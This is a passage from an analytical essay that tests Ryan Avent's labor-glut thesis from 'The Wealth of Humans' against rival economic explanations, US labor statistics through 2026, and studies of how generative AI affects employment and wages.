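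The trilemma also wrongly treats high productivity and high pay as a single feature. Teachers' pay can rise for decades even if each teacher teaches no more children, because schools have to compete for staff with more productive employers. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, which Avent discusses in the book. Solar installers would get raises for the same reason if fewer other people were willing to do the job. Their low pay is therefore partly a result of the labor glut, so it can't be independent proof that new work will fail to absorb the surplus workers. The trilemma looks like a tendency that is strongest when labor is already abundant.

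### Which remedies would reduce the glut?

Avent told Social Europe that if he could do whatever he liked, he would start with larger wage subsidies and stronger demand across the economy, then move on to public investment. Strong demand makes employers compete for workers, which is the most direct way to reduce a labor glut. Wage subsidies are a stranger choice because they raise the incomes of low-paid workers without making labor more expensive for employers, and they may even draw more people into low-paid work. If Amazon doesn't automate its warehouses because workers are cheap, subsidizing those workers won't lead it to automate.

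Education offers workers only limited help. Avent thinks a degree still leads to higher pay, but that the level of education needed for fast-growing pay keeps rising out of most people's reach. Graduates who fall short of that level take lower-level jobs, where they compete with people who have less schooling. Officer calls the result an "accreditation glut," in which employers demand more qualifications for entry-level jobs while offering lower pay.

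Shorter hours would reduce the supply of labor directly. Avent suggested to Kingsley that people could work fewer hours while the government subsidized their wages, and he told Bedell that German unions had bargained to share work as well as profits. The bracero study suggests that firms would respond partly by automating. Hourly pay might then rise less than supporters expect, but productivity would grow faster.

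Avent expected governments to combine wage subsidies with a job guarantee to keep everyone employed. The guarantee's effect on the labor glut depends almost entirely on its wage. If the wage is decent, private employers have to match it or lose their staff, and some will buy machines instead. A poverty wage adds little to what the market already offers.

By Avent's logic, a basic income should be the most powerful of these remedies, because it would let everyone refuse the worst jobs, and firms would then have to pay more or automate. Yet Avent regards basic income as the "logical end point" of a long process, not as something for the near future.

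Avent's doubts about a basic income are mostly political and social. It would replace the money people earn from a job, but not the structure and sense of purpose they get from working, or the way a job shows others that they are contributing. It would also break the link between benefits and work on which existing welfare states depend. Avent told Bedell that 30 to 40% of the population might end up paying heavy taxes to support everyone else, and that voters would not accept this without a much deeper crisis of work. He pointed out that the welfare states of the 20th century came only after workers had formed unions, won the vote and built labor parties. He expected governments to reach a basic income indirectly, starting with more free public services and wage subsidies.

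### Moving to where the work pays

Avent is more enthusiastic about migration because of what he calls social capital, the shared habits and knowledge that make a company, city or country productive. One example is a company's way of handling information and solving problems, which no single employee possesses and rivals can't easily copy.

This explains why Avent thinks poor countries can build modern factories and still lag behind. It also explains why educated people become more productive when they move from a poor country to a rich one. Pritchett and Hani (2019), in *The Economics of International Migrations*, describe the resulting "place premium", the large differences in pay between countries that remain after researchers allow for differences in workers' skills. Avent concludes that moving people to rich countries would help them more than improving their schools would.

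Social capital is hard for workers to take with them. Someone who leaves a company can't use much of its culture elsewhere, so individual employees have little bargaining power, and most of the benefit goes to the owners. As for cities, Avent told Bedell that anyone lucky enough to have bought a home in central London in 1980 had received a huge share of the city's social wealth. He suggested taxing land, or building far more homes so that others could move in.

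Migration doesn't fit neatly with the rest of his argument. If newcomers make labor cheaper where they settle, firms there have less reason to automate, as Lewis found with metal plants. The migrants may still gain so much that the world as a whole is far better off. Migration also raises a worry about social capital. *The New Economic Case for Migration Restrictions* (2016) examines the argument that migrants could bring low productivity with them, offsetting the gains from moving. Anyone who believes, as Avent does, that productivity depends on shared habits has to take that possibility seriously.

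The politics are harder still. Avent thinks that generous welfare states tend to develop in countries whose people see themselves as one nation, and that generous benefits give those people a reason to limit immigration. He liked the idea of a public fund that would own a share of new technology, much as some countries save their oil income. But if only citizens own the fund, immigrant workers become second-class. If immigrants get a share too, voters may want to keep them out, which leaves people in poor countries worse off. Strong unions can raise similar problems, because they sometimes win higher pay for members by excluding other workers.

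Avent ends the book by asking readers to be "as generous as we can be." He admitted to Social Europe that he didn't "have the answer" to who should share in the gains.

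## Rival explanations and the evidence since 2016

If Avent is right, a rich country with fast-improving digital technology and thin safety nets should have high employment, weak pay for ordinary workers, slow productivity growth and a falling labor share. Lasting mass unemployment would count against his thesis. So would several years of strong pay growth for the lowest-paid, unless something else had made workers scarce.

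His prediction about productivity could also fail on its own. If pay stays weak and the labor share keeps falling while output per hour rises sharply, a labor glut may well exist, but it isn't stopping firms from automating.

Even a country with all four symptoms might not have the glut Avent describes, because other explanations predict much the same things.

### Stagnation, policy and market power

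Aaron Benanav, who writes about the history of automation and work, agrees with Avent that weak demand for labor leads to mass underemployment rather than mass unemployment. But he blames slow growth, not a leap in technology. He traces the slow growth to too many factories worldwide competing for the same customers. Firms in that position have little reason to expand.

An industry adds workers only if its output grows faster than its output per worker. Suppose factories raise output per worker by 3% a year. If they sell 4% more each year, they need about 1% more workers. If sales growth slows to 1%, they need about 2% fewer, even though technology is improving no faster than before. Until the 1960s, the factories that improved fastest also tended to add the most jobs, because their prices fell and customers bought more. Manufacturing's share of American workers fell from 22% in 1970 to 8%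 in 2017.

If Avent is right, firms should respond to a scarcity of workers by buying the machines they have put off buying, and productivity growth should pick up. Productivity should respond much less on Benanav's account, because firms have not put off buying many machines.

The economist Dean Baker blames unemployment and low wages on bad economic policy. He mocked a New York Times debate on automation for worrying about surging productivity during "the slowest productivity growth on record." He thought people liked to blame automation because it made these problems look like results of technology rather than policy. Avent has an answer to the productivity objection, which is Weldon's test again, but the policy objection is harder to dismiss. Governments and central banks influence how much people spend, how exposed workers are to foreign competition, and how easily they can form unions.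 If a change in policy raised low-end pay within a few years while the technology kept improving, that would support Baker's explanation. Avent also wants stronger demand, so the two could support the same remedy even if they disagree about the cause.

Jason Furman and Peter Orszag, former economic officials under President Obama, suggested that weaker competition could be a common cause of slow productivity growth and rising inequality. A firm with few rivals is under less pressure to invest or improve. It can charge customers more and, if its workers have few other employers to choose from, pay them less. This would slow productivity growth and reduce labor's share of income without large numbers of displaced workers.

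One way to tell a labor glut from employer market power is to see how minimum wages affect employment. In Avent's glut, firms pay the last worker roughly what that worker adds, so forcing wages up eliminates jobs, as in the earlier numerical example. An employer with market power pays workers less than they add, so it can afford a raise and still want to keep everyone. Economists also look at how readily people quit when a firm cuts pay. If hardly anyone leaves, the firm has a lot of power over its workers.

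### When workers became scarce

American employers struggled to fill jobs after the pandemic, which made the period a fairly good test of Avent's claim that abundant labor holds down pay. The economists David Autor, Arindrajit Dube and Annie McGrew found that pay rose fastest for the lowest-paid workers, reversing part of the growth in wage inequality since 1980. Young workers without college degrees also became more likely to leave for higher-paying employers.

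Avent would expect scarcity to raise pay, so the pay gains fit his mechanism, but they fit his diagnosis less well. If technology had been building up a surplus of workers for decades, it is odd that a few years of strong demand could use up so much of it. Baker's explanation fits this better, and so does Furman and Orszag's, since employers were competing harder for staff.

Productivity responded only modestly. It grew by 1.8% a year between late 2019 and mid-2025, according to investingLive's *US labor costs preliminary for Q2 1.6% versus 1.5% estimate* (2025), a little below the average of 2.1% since 1947. This is roughly what Benanav would expect. Avent could reply that intangible capital takes years to build up, and that a few years of labor scarcity is a short test.

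Other evidence raises doubts about how much displacement there was. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024), in *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market*, calculated the share of American jobs in each occupation back to 1880 and measured how quickly the mix changed. The years from 1990 to 2017 were the most stable in the record. The mix changed much faster when people were leaving farms, and again between 1940 and 1970.

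This is a serious problem for Avent, who wrote his book near the end of that calm period. Technology that displaced enough workers to flood the labor market should have moved many of them into different occupations. He could say that low wages preserved many old jobs, or that a journalist who loses work to a better journalist may still find a worse job in journalism. Both replies are reasonable, but they make his thesis harder to test.

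Deming and colleagues' findings on low-paid services also fit poorly with Avent's thesis. Jobs such as cleaning, food preparation and home health care grew rapidly in the 1990s and 2000s, then stopped growing as a share of employment after 2010. If displaced workers were crowding into these jobs, the share should have kept rising as pay fell. Deming and colleagues think it probably stopped because labor costs rose.

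Retail did not develop as Avent expected either. Cashiers' wages were low, but retail sales employment still fell by 25% between 2013 and 2023, a loss of 850,000 jobs, while the economy as a whole added more than 19 million. Productivity also grew faster in retail sales than in other sectors. Online retailers seem largely responsible for these changes, and they had no shops and so no tills to automate. Low wages give a shop less reason to replace its cashiers with machines, but they don't protect those jobs from a competitor that needs no cashiers.

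Some of the jobs that replaced retail work look more like Avent's picture. Online shopping created work for delivery drivers, stockers and people who fill orders. But most of the recent growth was in well-paid occupations. Jobs in science, technology, engineering and mathematics rose from 6.5% of employment in 2010 to nearly 10% in 2024.

### The official figures in 2026

The latest figures fit Avent's predictions about jobs and pay better than his prediction about productivity. The table takes jobs and earnings from *The Employment Situation* (2026), compensation and the labor share from a September release (2026), and output per hour from *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, all published by the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

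| Measure | Latest figure | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 4.0%, down from 4.5% a year earlier | November 2026 |
| Share of people aged 16 and over with a job | 59.3%, down from 59.6% a year earlier | November 2026 |
| Average hourly earnings, before inflation | Up 3.0% over the year | November 2026 |
| Hourly compensation, after inflation | Down 0.1% over the year | Second quarter of 2026 |
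| Output per hour | Up 2.1% over the year | Third quarter of 2026 |
| Labor share | 52.8%, the lowest since the series began in 1947 | Second quarter of 2026 |

The United States does not have mass unemployment, but its labor market is weaker than the 4.0% unemployment rate suggests. The number of people with jobs fell slightly over the year, and unemployment dropped because about a million people left the labor force. An aging population probably explains some of those departures. PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reported that employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when economists had expected them to add 90,000.

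Productivity growth of 2.1% is far better than the 0.3% of 2016, and it may be speeding up. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports an annualized rate of 3.6% for the latest quarter, though quarterly rates vary widely.

The labor share has probably fallen by less since the third quarter of 2016 than the nearly six points suggested by the 58.4% estimate published for that quarter in early 2017. Statisticians revise the series, and a chart in Phillips's *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) shows the share mostly between 54% and 57% since 2010. A broader measure is also at a record low. Pay and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), which puts 2026 on course to be the only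 year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

The American economy of 2026 looks a little like the earlier numerical example after the robots arrived, with everyone still at work, and less like an economy where low wages have kept firms from automating.

Still, the same figures have other possible explanations. Inflation can lower real pay without any new technology, as it did in Britain after 2007. Market power would also raise profits at workers' expense. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) reports that corporate profits rose by $400.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026, but national totals can't show whether those profits went to firms that had replaced workers or to firms that faced little competition.

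AI could make the two explanations hard to separate. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned in November that a few winning companies might get most of the gains from machines that replace labor, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026). He said there had been "relatively little displacement" so far, but AI might already be replacing some younger workers.

### Does AI cost people jobs or pay?

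Studies of generative AI are a more direct test than national figures, because researchers can compare workers who are more and less exposed to one technology. In the best-known study, from 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen sorted occupations by how much of the work AI could do and used records from the payroll company ADP to follow employment by age. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to less exposed ones after late 2022. Older workers in the same occupations saw little difference.

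If AI caused this, it is closer to what the end-of-work writers predicted than to Avent's glut, at least within those occupations. The young people might have taken worse jobs elsewhere, which would fit Avent's thesis, but the comparison doesn't show whether they did.

It is not clear that AI caused this. A 2026 Brookings review judged the evidence inconclusive and described several studies that point the other way. Sarah Eckhardt and Nathan Goldschlag, using a public survey, found that unemployment had risen less among workers in occupations exposed to AI. Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet found that job advertisements in exposed occupations began to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT came out and while interest rates were rising. Exposed occupations may also differ in other ways, such as how much firms overhired during the pandemic.

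Danish data allow a closer look because they show which workers and employers actually use AI. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, covering 11 highly exposed occupations, including accountants, journalists, office clerks and software developers. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, then compared people who used chatbots with similar people who didn't, before and after the technology arrived.

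Two years after ChatGPT's release, a Danish study found that chatbots had no effect on earnings or hours, and it ruled out average effects larger than 2%. Employment of young workers in exposed occupations had fallen in Denmark too, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that didn't, which makes AI a less likely cause.

Humlum and Vestergaard also found some of the new tasks that Acemoglu and Restrepo think can restore demand for labor. About 17% of chatbot users at workplaces with active AI programs had taken on new tasks, such as checking what the chatbot produced. Of all the users surveyed, 85% put the time they saved into other work.

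These findings don't support Avent's thesis, but the study design would miss the kind of harm he describes. A labor glut lowers pay for everyone who competes for the same jobs, whether or not they use the technology. If chatbots had cut the pay of all Danish accountants by 5%, comparing those who use chatbots with those who don't would not reveal the cut. The records also stop in December 2024, and AI systems have become far more capable since then.

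*The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) compares occupations instead, and its results are the closest yet to what Avent predicted. The study covers American office-based industries such as finance, information and professional services. It uses an existing estimate of each occupation's exposure, meaning the share of its tasks that AI could do or speed up, and compares changes in pay after November 2022. Its figures compare an occupation at the 90th percentile of exposure with one at the 10th.

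| Outcome | Difference for highly exposed occupations |
|---|---|
| Median hourly wage, official survey, 2025 | 4.9% lower |
| Wages in job advertisements, 2026 | 8.7% lower |
| Starting wages in new jobs, 2026 | 10.8% lower |
| Employment | No detectable change |
| Workers moving straight to another job each year | 2.8 percentage points lower |
| Workers leaving for a long spell without a job | No detectable change |

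The starting-wage figure is the least reliable, because the data company estimates many of those wages from job titles, locations and similar information. But the official survey and the advertisements both show a drop. Azar and colleagues also adjusted for remote work and for how different industries respond to interest rates, which addresses some of the objections to the ADP study.

So pay fell in exposed occupations while employment held up, which is Avent's central claim. Exposed workers also seem to have had fewer other jobs to go to. Before ChatGPT, roughly one worker in ten moved straight to a new job each year, and high exposure lowered that by more than a quarter. (Azar and colleagues call these other jobs "outside options." Avent's argument depends on something else, which is what people can live on without any job.)

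Pay may have fallen for a slightly different reason from the one Avent gave. Azar and colleagues found that, on average, a 1% lower wage went with about a 2.3% higher rate of workers leaving. After ChatGPT's release, this response to pay weakened considerably in highly exposed jobs and hardly changed in the least exposed ones. Employers of exposed workers could therefore cut pay, or hold back raises, with less fear of losing people. Furman and Orszag worry about this kind of market power, but here technology seems to have increased it. Avent had seen a version of this too, since he thought the mere threat of automation put employees in a weak position when they asked for a raise.

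Azar and colleagues found that people in exposed occupations mostly stayed where they were and earned less. They did not find many displaced workers. Because the study compares occupations with one another, it can't establish whether AI has lowered pay across the economy. Wages in exposed occupations might have grown more slowly than elsewhere.

### One pool of workers or many?

Avent thinks of displaced workers as joining "a single mass pool" of labor. The history of computers in offices suggests there are several pools, with barriers between them.

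Autor and Thompson compare two kinds of clerk whose work looked equally easy to computerize around 1980. Accounting clerks recorded transactions and reconciled statements, while inventory clerks checked stock, kept records and worked out prices. Computers took over much of the routine work in both occupations. Over the following decades, accounting clerks' wages rose by 39% and their employment fell by 32%, while inventory clerks' wages fell by 13% and their employment rose by 175%.

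Inventory clerks fit Avent's labor glut almost perfectly, since more and more people were doing the job for less money. Handheld scanners and stock systems had taken over the difficult parts, so almost anyone could apply. Software took the filing and arithmetic out of accounting clerks' work, by contrast, but left the harder problems.

Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations between 1980 and 2018. They measured the expertise each occupation required by how specialized the words in its task descriptions were. When that measure rose by one standard deviation, wages rose by 18% and employment tended to fall. When it dropped, wages fell and employment tended to grow.

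Avent's thesis therefore works best for jobs that technology has made easier to enter. Azar and colleagues' results are consistent with this. High exposure to AI lowered pay by about 7.5% in junior positions and 3.2% in mid-level ones, with no clear effect on senior staff. It also lowered pay for junior workers over 40, so age alone doesn't explain the pattern.

Amazon's warehouses, Avent's favorite example, could even come to support a rival explanation. Autor and Thompson point out that Amazon's inventory systems first made warehouse work simpler, which opened it to more people. The company now plans to replace more than half a million warehouse jobs with robots, and the remaining work could become more technical and better paid. But the people who lose their jobs may not qualify for it. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that new kinds of expertise usually benefit different workers from the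 ones whose skills have lost their value. The displaced workers would still need other work, and Avent's question about what that work will pay would still apply to them.

### "A little before its time"

By 2026, people worried about AI had started making arguments much like Avent's. The essayist David Oks wrote that ordinary people needn't fear for their jobs, because people working with AI would still outperform AI alone. One critic accepted much of this but thought it proved very little, since workers could all stay employed and still lose out through lower pay, fewer entry-level openings and a growing share of income for the owners of the technology. The critic's argument is close to Avent's thesis but leaves out his point about safety nets.

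Avent noticed the change in mood. In an interview about a new book, published as Talking Headways' *(Unedited) Podcast Transcript 581*, he called *The Wealth of Humans* "a little before its time" and said he wished it were coming out now. He also described it as "sort of about robots taking the jobs," although he had once complained that other people misread it that way.

The remark gives the book a little too much credit, since the book was meant to explain the 2010s rather than forecast the 2020s. If AI is now pushing down pay in exposed occupations, Avent's mechanism is more believable, but that doesn't show that digital technology was having the same effect in 2016. By then, low-paid service jobs had already stopped growing as a share of employment, and the mix of occupations was changing more slowly than at any time since 1880.
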